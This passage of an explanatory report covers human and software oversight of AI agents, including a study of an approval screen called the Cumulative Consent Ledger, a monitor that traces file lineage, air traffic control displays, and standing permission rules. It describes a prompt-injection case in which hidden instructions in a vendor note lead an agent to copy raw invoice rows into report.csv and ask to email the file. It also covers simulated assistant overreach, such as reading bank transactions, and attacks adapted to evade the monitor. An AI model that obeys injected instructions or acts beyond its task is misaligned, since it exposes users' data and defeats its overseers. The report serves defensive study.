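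Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without an interruption.

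Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who find the agent easy to supervise may also be the ones who keep using it, so the difference may not come from learning. The data predates auto mode, so users who wanted fewer prompts had to change the settings themselves.

Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with preventing harm. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common, at 32%, was that people were supplying missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. An operator may be good at redirecting an agent's work and still miss a dangerous command, which can run in less than a second.

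How closely a person can watch an agent also depends on how long it works. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, which exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective monitoring.

An agent can reduce the need for constant watching by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. An agent can ask only about what it recognises as uncertain. Once OpenClaw had lost the instruction to wait, it had no apparent reason to ask Yue anything.

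## Showing the user's restrictions and an action's consequences at approval

An agent that has lost an instruction won't ask about it, but an approval screen could still show the instruction to the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues built such a screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which displays the user's original words beside the pending action, with a short statement of the action's consequences. They compared it with three plainer screens in a study published in November 2026.

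### How a permitted email breaks the restriction

In the invoice case, the user asks for summary totals only. The agent then reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions (a technique called prompt injection). These instructions lead the agent to select raw invoice rows and write them to report.csv. The agent then asks to email the file to the auditor.

Software that checks only the email finds nothing wrong with it. The earlier steps look harmless too, since an agent needs the rows to calculate totals and has to save its work somewhere.

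Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier events or to the material a file was made from. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the request itself. Highlighting the recipient would help a reviewer spot a local violation, but not the violation involving report.csv.

The study's attacker succeeds only if the forbidden effect happens. Refusing the email therefore defeats the attack, even though the agent has already obeyed the hidden instructions. The same violation could happen without an attacker if the agent misunderstood what the auditor was supposed to receive.

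### Tracing what a file was made from

The ledger gets its facts from a monitor, software outside the agent. The monitor records the calls the agent issues, with their arguments and effects, rather than relying on the agent's account of its work. Relying on such an account caused the false ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study.

The monitor uses this record to work out each file's lineage, the set of sources behind it. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

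L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits at least the sources of all its inputs. If the agent copied report.csv into an archive and renamed it, the archive's lineage would still include the raw rows. The rule is cautious, because a file inherits an input's sources even if the agent copied nothing from that input.

Lineage alone can't settle the invoice case, because a correct file of totals is also derived from the raw rows. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a related method with the same problem. Each piece of data carries a label listing who may read it, and anything made from two pieces may go only to people on both lists. By that rule, if only the finance staff may read the raw rows, the auditor may not receive totals calculated from them unless somebody decides that the totals are safe to release.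 Kolluri and colleagues considered letting the agent ask for a label to be relaxed, but decided that the right answer depends too much on the situation. They prefer to have a person approve the individual call.

Hossain and colleagues' monitor instead takes a policy that can name permitted transformations as well as permitted recipients. It checks "summary totals only" against how the outgoing file was derived, so it can in principle pass a file of sums and object to a file of copied rows. It returns one of three verdicts:

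- **Unknown**, if the record of the file's lineage is incomplete.
- **Violation**, if the record is complete and the projected effect breaks the policy.
- **Allowed**, in all other cases.

Without a separate verdict for missing evidence, the system would have to treat a gap in the record as either safe or unsafe.

### The ledger's four design principles

The screen follows four principles, each of which adds something that an ordinary prompt leaves out or gets from the agent.

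The system quotes the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory. It also ties the review to the exact action by taking the tool, file and recipient from the monitor rather than from the agent's paraphrase, and by checking again if any of them change after the review. Without that second check, the agent could get approval for one email and send another.

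The third principle is to state the consequence of the pending action by combining the action with its relevant history. For report.csv, this statement connects the raw rows to the pending email and appears directly above the decision buttons. Finally, every claim has to be checkable. The interface highlights the two events behind the statement in the file's history, lets the reviewer open them, and shows any gaps in the evidence.

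The screen never displays the monitor's verdict. If the ledger had displayed "violation", the researchers could not have told whether people did better because of the layout or because they had been told the answer.

### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
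- The action-grounded prompt added the exact arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment.
- The chronological log added the user's original authorisation and every recorded event in time order.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log, rearranged according to the four principles.

After two practice trials, each person decided on six benign and six malicious requests. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and had up to 12 steps. This gave 120 decisions on malicious requests and 120 on benign ones for each screen.

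| Screen | Unsafe approved | Legitimate approved | Decisions correct | Comprehension | Median time | Workload (0–100) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 68.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Action-grounded prompt | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 73.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 77.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
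| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 80.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first screen to the last. Legitimate approvals also fell, by about six percentage points, so the fuller screens may have made people both better at judging requests and more reluctant to approve them. Hossain and colleagues don't report sensitivity or response bias, which would separate these two effects, but both can be calculated from the pooled counts.

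| Screen | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Action-grounded prompt | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| Chronological log | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Ledger | 1.77 | −0.19 |

Both numbers changed at every step. Reviewers became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and their leaning towards approval weakened.

Greater caution (c) accounts for more of the fall in unsafe approvals than better judgement (d′) does. If only c had changed, with d′ still at 1.26, unsafe approvals would have fallen from 55% to about 33%, but legitimate approvals would have dropped to about 79%. If only d′ had risen, unsafe approvals would have fallen to about 45%, and legitimate approvals would have risen to about 95%. Better judgement mainly offset the effect of the extra caution on legitimate approvals.

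The change in caution (c) is also more certain than the change in skill (d′). A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.84 for the shift in c between the first and last screens, and −0.02 to 1.06 for the rise in d′. The true uncertainty is probably larger because each person made 12 decisions. The data are consistent with a real gain in skill, but they don't quite rule out that the fuller screens mainly made people warier.

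Extra caution suited this study, in which half of the requests were malicious. Suppose instead that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and reviewers behave as they did here. With the conventional prompt, they would approve five or six of the unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would approve two or three and wrongly refuse about 140. Each additional unsafe action stopped would therefore come with roughly 19 more wrong refusals, which may be acceptable for bank transfers but not for calendar invitations. At the median times, reviewing all 1,000 requests would take about nine hours with the ledger, compared with four and a half with the conventional prompt. Reviewers who rarely saw a violation might also stop reading, as the people answering routine coding prompts seem to have done.

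The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better. The ledger scored best, and Hossain and colleagues describe confidence as better calibrated with it than with the log. But the score also improves when people are right more often. Someone who gave every decision the same confidence, equal to the share they got right, would score about 0.174 with the log and 0.155 with the ledger. The actual scores were lower than those figures by 0.010 and 0.012, so people's confidence was hardly more informative with the ledger. The score also averages over all decisions, so it can't show whether people were confident when they approved unsafe requests, which was the danger with the faster display in the Magentic-UI study.

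### Whether the restriction itself helped

The chronological log is the first interface to show the user's restriction. Unsafe approvals fell from 52 of 120 with the action-grounded prompt to 39 of 120 with the log. But the log also added the full history of events, so the study can't show how much of the difference, if any, came from the restriction. The combined effect, a fall of 10.8 percentage points, is also uncertain. Treating the decisions as independent gives a 95% interval from a fall of 23 points to a rise of about one point.

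A reviewer who saw the restriction but not the history would know that the auditor should get only totals, and so would have a reason to open report.csv when asked to approve sending it. If the screen offers no way to open the file, the reviewer will be suspicious but have no evidence, and will probably refuse more requests of both kinds. A reviewer who saw only the history would know that raw rows went into the file but would have no reason to object.

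How much the display helps may also depend on who is reviewing. The volunteers were judging someone else's instructions in prepared scenarios. A user who typed "summary totals only" ten minutes earlier may gain little from seeing the words again, while a colleague who takes over the approval, or a user who returns to the task after a day, could gain much more.

The evidence that the restriction helps is clearer for software. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's policy from their monitor, it caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120. Without the restriction, it could only warn about actions that looked sensitive in general. The restriction might help a person in the same way, but a person may not read it, while a program always applies the policy it is given.

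The last step, from the log to the ledger, is a cleaner comparison because both contain the same facts. People approved ten fewer unsafe requests with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for task type, task length, trial order, and differences between people and between scenarios. The adjusted difference was −7.9 percentage points (95% credible interval −19.7 to 3.8). Under their model, the ledger probably helped, but it may have made no difference or even done slight harm. For legitimate requests, the adjusted difference was −1.7 points (−10.9 to 7.5).

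The adjusted gain in comprehension, 5.1 points, was just as uncertain (−4.1 to 14.8), but people decided about five seconds faster (interval roughly 0.1 to 11 seconds). The ledger was about as tiring as the log. Rearranging the evidence may reduce the work of piecing it together, but people still have to read it.

If the consequence statement itself caused the benefit, the benefit should have been greatest where the log required the most piecing together. The results only partly fit this.

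| Type of violation | Unsafe approvals with the log | Unsafe approvals with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 of 40 (25%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 (36%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |
| In a 12-step workflow | 20 of 60 (33%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Dependent on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 (23%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

The ledger seemed to help more in long workflows, but the improvement was nearly the same for local violations, which need no history, as for cumulative ones. There was no improvement for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. One explanation is that the prominent statement made people read more carefully in general. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress a long chain too much, and that a small diagram of the file's lineage might work better. The groups overlap and are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

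The researchers didn't preregister their analyses, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to them before seeing the data. With 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful volunteers could have shifted a group's result. Researchers would need about 455 decisions on unsafe requests for each screen, nearly four times as many as this study had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 32.5% to 24.2%. They would need even more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

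### When the monitor misses something

The volunteers saw only correct consequence statements. In real use, the monitor would have to identify the consequences itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested it separately, without human participants. They wrote 36 pairs of scenarios, each pair containing an attack and a harmless version, and kept 24 for the final test. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, acted as the agents.

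The test compared approving every action with using a gate that blocked any action the monitor judged to be a violation or unknown. With the Llama agent, the gate cut the share of attacks that ended in an unauthorised effect from 43.3% (52 of 120) to 5.0% (6 of 120). With the Qwen agent, the share fell from 48.3% to 5.8%. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs with the gate. Because the baseline approved everything, the results don't show how much the gate would add to a human reviewer. The agents are also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, some of which almost never follow hidden instructions, so the figures without the gate probably overstate how often a current agent would be hijacked.

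A second test checked the monitor's verdicts at 120 points where an action would break the policy and 120 where it wouldn't. The monitor flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five of the permitted actions and returned "unknown" for two. Like people, it did worse on cumulative violations, catching 69 of 80 compared with 38 of 40 local ones.

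Removing parts of the monitor, or making its job harder, had large effects.

| Version tested | Cumulative violations caught (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) | Unauthorised effects in attack runs (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| No accumulated history | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's policy | 30 | 15 | 27 |
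| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Some events missing from the record | 51 | 8 | 8 |

The last row is probably the most relevant to ordinary companies, whose agents use tools from many suppliers that may not report everything they do. The gate still stopped most attacks when events were missing, but partly by blocking unknowns, and only 76.7% of harmless runs finished.

The monitor outperformed the human reviewers on these tests. With unknowns blocked, it would have stopped 113 of 120 violations and wrongly stopped 7 of 120 harmless actions. Reviewers using the ledger refused 91 unsafe requests and 17 legitimate ones. The comparison isn't fair, because the cases were different and the monitor had complete records and a policy it could apply. Still, the results suggest that asking people to judge what software can already decide may waste their attention.

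Hossain and colleagues propose that the gate should handle the clear cases and send the unknowns to a reviewer, with the missing evidence stated explicitly. At the rates in their test, 1,000 requests containing 10 violations would produce about 17 unknowns, which might be few enough for a person to read properly. The gate would also block about 50 requests, 41 of them wrongly. Users would want a way to appeal the wrong blocks, and would then be tempted to overrule the correct ones too.

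A missed violation is more dangerous on the ledger than on an ordinary prompt because the ledger looks thorough. Suppose the monitor fails to connect report.csv with the raw rows and wrongly reports that the attachment was built from the reconciled invoices. The reviewer would see the restriction, the exact recipient and that statement, with no apparent contradiction. A careful reviewer could catch the error if the displayed history still includes the event that selected the raw rows. If the recorder never captured that event, neither the ledger nor the log would reveal the error.

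To illustrate the difference with invented but plausible figures, suppose the monitor passed about 58 of 1,000 violations as allowed. If reviewers trusted the screen and approved these as readily as legitimate requests, about 50 would go ahead. If the evidence was still in the history and reviewers read it as well as the volunteers read the log, only about 19 would. The checkable links are meant to help reviewers stop more violations, but they work only if people open them, and some participants in the Magentic-UI studies didn't open every screenshot. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries to measure how often reviewers catch them.

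### Displaying limits that software enforces

The ledger listed "summary totals only" as a restriction the user had stated. No published experiment seems to have isolated how displaying enforced constraints affects people's answers to an AI agent's approval requests.

The effect of showing the user's restrictions at approval is hard to predict, because an enforced restriction that covers an action usually removes the need to ask. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that checks an agent's tool calls. In the paper's example, the user forbids sending files from outside a project folder to external recipients. The agent later compresses a sensitive file from outside that folder and tries to email the archive. ConLeash tracks the file's origin through the compression and blocks the email without asking anyone.

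Requests that reach a reviewer have therefore often already passed the constraints. For report.csv, a display could truthfully show that software had confirmed the auditor as an approved recipient. This might help one reviewer focus on the file's contents, but it might lead another to assume that the whole request is safe. A display could reduce that risk by also listing what the software had not checked, in this case whether the file contained only totals.

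Michael and Roesner distinguish systems that ask a person because the software has found a problem from systems that rely on the person to judge whether an action complies. Telling users that an action breaks a rule and asking whether to make an exception comes close to recommending refusal, so an experiment would have to distinguish this prompt from a neutral list of limits. A display can also encourage the user to loosen a restriction. When the system in *AC4A* (2026) denies an agent access, its dashboard shows which permission is missing and guides the user towards adding it. This is useful if the denial was a mistake, but it presents the constraint as an obstacle to remove.

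Li and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of showing users an enforced limit. When an agent asks to email a financial report, for example, ConLeash's prompt offers permissions restricted to certain files and recipients, and software enforces the one the user picks. In a study with 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with a prompt whose lasting permission covered the whole tool. They were also more confident about what they had permitted, with a median rating of 5 out of 5 for ConLeash and 3 for the other prompt. Li and colleagues don't report whether participants refused more bad actions, and the two prompts differed in the choices they offered as well as the limits they displayed.

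Research on enforcement often leaves out the human decision. Kolluri and colleagues count how often their agent would need approval and assume that a person would grant it whenever the agent goes on to complete the task. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but a computer generated the approvals at random. Such tests show that a gate enforces the decisions it receives, but not whether people would make good decisions.

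*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason to run the missing experiment. Before supervising a simulated assistant, participants said how it should handle examples such as reading their private messages without being asked. One group then set rules for broad categories of action, and many chose to have the assistant ask them each time. When it asked about actions matching examples they had answered with "never", they approved 24 of 56. The prompts described the action in the same words for every group and didn't remind people of their earlier answers. Some participants may have forgotten those answers, while others may have changed their minds once they saw the particular case. A reminder would help only those who had forgotten.

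A direct test could show every reviewer the exact action and independently vary whether the screen quotes the user's restriction and whether it includes the event history. Comparing the four combinations would separate the effects that Hossain and colleagues' log introduced together. Another group could see a list of the constraints that software had already enforced. The requests would need to include violations those constraints don't cover, since those are the cases where a reassuring list could do harm. For now, the nearest experiments come from air traffic control, where displays show the physical limits on safe action rather than what is permitted.

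## Showing air traffic controllers the limits on safe action

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Software can predict that two aircraft will come too close and recommend a new heading for one of them. A good heading and a dangerous one look alike on the screen, so the controller has much the same problem as someone reading an approval prompt.

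In 1992, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design for the control rooms of industrial plants. An ecological interface displays the constraints that any safe action must satisfy and leaves the choice of action to the operator. An operator who sees the constraints can judge a proposed solution instead of taking it on trust, and can find solutions the software didn't propose.

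Designers identify the constraints by describing the system at several levels, from its overall purpose down to its physical parts. In air traffic control, safe separation depends on how aircraft move relative to each other, which depends on each aircraft's position and speed. A display that includes the connections between levels, called means-ends links, lets a controller trace a blocked heading to the aircraft that blocks it.

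### Building the solution space diagram

The solution space diagram applies this idea to a single aircraft. In an invented example, aircraft A flies north at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour). Aircraft B is 20 miles north and 20 miles east of A, at the same altitude, and flies west at 400 knots. Both will reach the same point in three minutes. The software draws A's diagram in four steps:

1. It calculates how A moves relative to B, by subtracting B's velocity from A's: V(relative) = V(A) − V(B). Here the result points north-east, straight at B.
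2. It draws a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and two lines from A that just touch the circle's sides. If A's relative velocity points between these lines, A will come too close to B. The angle between the lines is 2 × sin⁻¹(5/d), where d is the distance to B. At 28.3 miles, this is about 20 degrees.
3. It shifts the resulting triangle by B's velocity. Controllers give instructions as ordinary headings and speeds, and after the shift they can compare these directly with the triangle. A is in conflict if the tip of the line showing its own heading and speed lies inside.
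4. It draws two circles for A's lowest and highest possible speeds. The ring between them contains every speed and heading available to A. Each nearby aircraft adds a triangle, and the part of the ring that no triangle covers is the solution space.

In the example, when A flies at 400 knots, B's triangle blocks every heading within about 20 degrees of A's present course. Changing speed alone won't help, because A would have to fly slower than 278 knots or faster than 575, and its range might be 350 to 450.

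Suppose the software recommends a right turn of 25 degrees. The controller sees that the proposed heading ends in the free area, close to the edge of the triangle. A would pass behind B at about 6 miles, so the advice is safe but leaves little margin. A controller who wants more room could turn A by 35 degrees and pass at about 8.5 miles. If a third aircraft's triangle covered both headings, the controller would reject the advice and might see that a left turn, taking A in front of B, was still free.

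The Maastricht control centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, has used a tool based on this research since March 2024, according to TU Delft (2024), the Dutch university where the research took place. The centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts but left controllers to work out the solutions.

### When the diagram is wrong

A clear display of the safe area is dangerous if its data are wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen themselves worried that people would keep trusting such a display.

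Many aircraft broadcast their own position, and studies have found errors of up to 7.5 miles in these reports, often because the report lags behind the aircraft. If B's report lagged by that much in the example, the diagram would show A's present heading as just safe, passing B at 5.3 miles, although the two aircraft were actually on course to collide. Software using the same report might recommend turning A left by 5 degrees. The diagram would show this turn leaving a comfortable gap of nearly 7 miles, but the real gap would be about 1.2 miles. The diagram would appear to confirm the advice because both rely on the same inaccurate report.

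The triangle opens towards B's reported position, 54 degrees to the right of north, while the radar screen shows B at 45 degrees. A careful controller could spot this mismatch with only one other aircraft, but with ten others and overlapping triangles, they would first have to work out which triangle belonged to which aircraft.

### The 2017 experiment with faulty position reports

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested whether showing the connections between triangles and aircraft helps. Their 16 participants were students and staff at TU Delft who knew the diagram well but had never worked as controllers. All could open the diagram for any aircraft. For eight of them, clicking on a triangle also highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and moving the mouse over an aircraft highlighted its triangle.

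Participants supervised a simulated system that occasionally recommended how to resolve a conflict or send an aircraft to its exit point. They had 30 seconds to rate their agreement and accept or reject the advice, after which the system would carry it out anyway. They could steer an aircraft by hand only after the system had given advice about it.

Each participant had two runs with orderly traffic (low complexity) and two with traffic crossing from many directions (high complexity), with about 11 aircraft at a time. In one run of each kind, one aircraft's reported position lagged 7.5 miles behind its actual position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. Participants knew that position errors could occur, but not how many or exactly what kind. The researchers mixed in runs without advice to make faults seem rarer.

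Participants thought aloud, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct only if the participant identified the faulty aircraft and explained that its report lagged. In complex traffic, participants with the links did this significantly more often (p = 0.046). With eight people per group, that p-value corresponds to about seven correct diagnoses against three, so changing one person's result could have made the difference non-significant. Borst and colleagues found no significant difference in orderly traffic. Bijsterbosch's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Ecological Interface Design* (2015), reports a significant improvement in both kinds of traffic, so the result for orderly traffic depends on the analysis.

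The links seem to have helped people locate the fault more than notice it. According to Bijsterbosch, participants in both groups could tell that something was wrong, but those with the links were better at finding the aircraft responsible. People who misdiagnosed the fault often thought the aircraft's reported position was off to one side, so they took dangerous advice to be merely inefficient, accepted it and adjusted it afterwards.

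Better diagnosis didn't clearly lead to better decisions about the advice. Bijsterbosch gives these counts:

| | Orderly traffic, no links | Orderly traffic, links | Complex traffic, no links | Complex traffic, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Correct advice rejected in runs without a fault | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 | 5 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

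Across both traffic levels, people accepted 79% of the wrong advice without the links and 60% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. They rejected correct advice about equally often with and without the links. Taken at face value, these counts give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3 without the links and 0.8 with them.

However, many participants accepted advice without necessarily believing it, because answering gave them control of the aircraft. They then steered it their own way. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button, which may have made it more convenient. An agent's approval screen could have the same problem if it lets people edit an action only after approving it, because its approval rate would include decisions to change the action.

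Some participants used the links much better than others. The quickest way to check advice was to click on the triangles near the proposed heading and then match each one to an aircraft with the mouse. The researchers deliberately didn't teach this method, and only three of the eight participants with links discovered it. Two of those three rejected nearly all the wrong advice. One participant without links did too, so it is hard to say how much the method helped, but training could plausibly matter as much as the display.

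### Taking over from the automation

In orderly traffic with a fault, people with the links took longer to check advice and opened more diagrams. Borst and colleagues had expected the opposite. Whether or not there was a fault, many used the links to look for problems and solutions before any advice arrived, then answered the advice mainly to take control.

Only six of the 16 participants followed the strategy the researchers had expected, checking the advice and then accepting or rejecting it. Going by the participants' numbers, the other ten included six of the eight people with links and four of the eight without. A difference of two people is weak evidence that the links caused the takeovers.

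The links didn't increase the number of manual commands either. People with the links gave 167 and people without them gave 182, which wasn't a significant difference. The task required at least 128 per group. The links may have changed the kind of intervention instead, since people with them gave 39 commands that changed only speed, compared with 24 in the other group. Borst and colleagues' explanation is that the links revealed more ways to solve a conflict, so people were more likely to prefer a solution other than the one offered.

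The simulator probably strengthened the effect. Some participants wanted to move a different aircraft from the one the advice concerned, but the simulator didn't allow it. Instead, they steered the available aircraft into the conflict zone of a distant one and corrected its course later. Everyone also received the same advice, so it couldn't match each person's usual way of working.

### When a takeover helps

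Whether people should take over depends on how often the automation is wrong and how often people make mistakes themselves. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pieces of advice are wrong, and people make a dangerous mistake in 2% of the solutions they work out themselves. Following all the advice leads to 10 dangerous outcomes, while replacing all of it leads to 20. If people catch half of the wrong advice and needlessly replace 50 good solutions, there are about six dangerous outcomes, five from wrong advice they miss and about one from the 55 solutions they work out themselves.

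Scrutiny is therefore most useful when it is selective. In the experiment, six of every 16 pieces of advice were wrong, so frequent takeovers were reasonable. Taking over that often from a system that is almost always right would do harm, unless people's own solutions were even safer.

This calculation assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the system's. Someone who rejects advice and then picks another heading from the same faulty diagram may steer the aircraft into the same danger. Taking over helps with a data fault only if the person finds the fault or checks the new solution against another source, such as the radar.

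Takeovers also use up attention. When new advice arrived while participants were steering an aircraft, most finished steering before they looked at it. Bijsterbosch found fewer losses of safe separation overall among participants with the links, but the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the extra scrutiny made the traffic safer.

### Later experiments

No later experiment seems to have repeated the comparison of linked and unlinked diagrams with faulty data. Westin, Borst and colleagues ran the closest test, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They worked with 34 professional controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. The controllers received advice as a heading line alone, the line with the solution space diagram, or the line with the diagram and a short text explanation.

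Adding the diagram or the text had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded to the advice, although acceptance tended to be lower. Their response seemed to depend on how much separation they liked to keep. Some of the advice came from a program that calculated the best solution by fixed criteria. As the display became more detailed, controllers whose usual margin was close to the program's tended to respond to this advice at least as favourably as before, while the others generally responded less favourably and changed it more. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the median change to the planned separation was zero in the first group and 2.57 miles in the second.

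This supports the idea that seeing the constraints makes disagreements easier to notice. Westin and colleagues conclude that a display should help people make an informed decision about advice, not necessarily agree with it more. But the study didn't deliberately include advice based on faulty data, so it can't show whether the diagram would have helped these professionals reject dangerous advice. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an EU summary of the project, adds that controllers were reluctant to base decisions on the system's output without inspecting it first.

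The way a display draws the constraints also affects people's decisions. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* (Lyu, Borst and colleagues, 2025) compared the solution space diagram with a display that marks conflict zones along an aircraft's planned path. People rated the diagram more favourably, but it offers many options, and their actions varied more with it. With the conflict-zone display, they responded faster and gave fewer commands, particularly in light traffic, but left smaller safety margins.

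Displays can improve people's understanding of a program more easily than their decisions. In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, ten participants understood a rerouting program's choices better when the display included the constraints that guided it. Zou's *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* also found that showing how a program works can improve understanding, but warns that time pressure and workload may limit its use in operations.

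Designers have handled this trade-off differently. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes showing controllers only the planned paths, the instructions ready to issue and any conflict alerts, with the reasons available on request. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, built the solution space into the planning program so that a controller could inspect the constraints behind each route. The program finds a route in about three milliseconds, fast enough for controllers to try out alternatives. Zou and colleagues have not yet tested whether controllers understand or trust it more.

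### What carries over to software agents

The solution space diagram works because its constraints are geometric, so every combination of speed and heading is either inside a triangle or outside all of them. The restriction "summary totals only", which some reviewers of AI agents saw in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, has no exact boundary. Someone has to interpret the words to decide whether a table of totals with one customer's name in it complies. Permission rules are also incomplete, which is how the report.csv email could pass them.

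Air traffic controllers work within human rules as well as physical limits. An aircraft's top speed is physical, but the 5-mile separation standard is a regulation, which Bijsterbosch classes as an "intentional" constraint. Software can draw this standard because it is a number applied to something measurable. Some limits on agents are similar, such as a spending cap or a maximum number of recipients. A screen could show a $400 payment against the $500 left in a budget, so the user could see at once that the payment fits and would leave only $100.

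Even the diagram shows only the limits that its model includes. In the 2017 experiment, all aircraft stayed at one altitude. Zou and colleagues recommend adding a safety buffer because their program doesn't account for the time aircraft take to turn or uncertainty about their paths. A display of an agent's budget would have a similar gap if it left out payments still being processed.

The links are easier to transfer to an agent approval screen than the geometry. If the screen marks a recipient as approved, the reviewer could click the mark to see the rule and the address the software checked. For report.csv, a link could open the file itself beside the monitor's statement of its contents. The link needs to open a second source, like the radar, rather than the log the monitor based its statement on.

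Takeovers would probably look different with software agents. A controller can replace advice in seconds by dragging a line on the screen, but the user of a coding agent might have to write the code by hand. A reviewer who sees a better option is therefore more likely to edit the request or give the agent new instructions. That could improve the result or use up the time the agent was supposed to save, so an experiment would have to count these changes separately from approvals and refusals.

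## Limits that users set in advance

A user who writes a standing rule decides before knowing exactly what the agent will try to do, whereas an air traffic controller judges each piece of advice as it arrives. Software then applies the rule the same way to every action. Whether such rules stop more bad actions depends on which ones people write. In an August 2026 experiment by Yan, most people wrote rules that postponed the decision.

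### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan recruited US adults who didn't work in the software industry and analysed the results of 113 of them. Each spent about 11 minutes on a simulated day with an AI assistant that handled email and a calendar in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and trip notes in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

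The participants supervised the assistant in one of three ways:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people had an automatic review. An AI model had compared each action with the task beforehand. It let eight actions run and passed ten doubtful ones to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

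The table compares the results.

| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Four standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Required actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% | High (at most 97.1%) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The upper limit of 97.1% follows from the 11 required actions, out of 385, that "never" rules blocked.

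The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

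The group that reviewed every action distinguished required actions from overreach fairly well, with rates that correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.7. Users of Hossain and colleagues' ledger distinguished legitimate requests from malicious ones about as well, although the tasks were very different.

Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but saved little time. People spent roughly 31 seconds writing the four rules and about 98 seconds answering the remaining prompts. The adjusted saving over approving everything was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. People who reused the rules on a second day would have no set-up time, so the saving would probably be clearer.

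### Where the 245 overreach actions went

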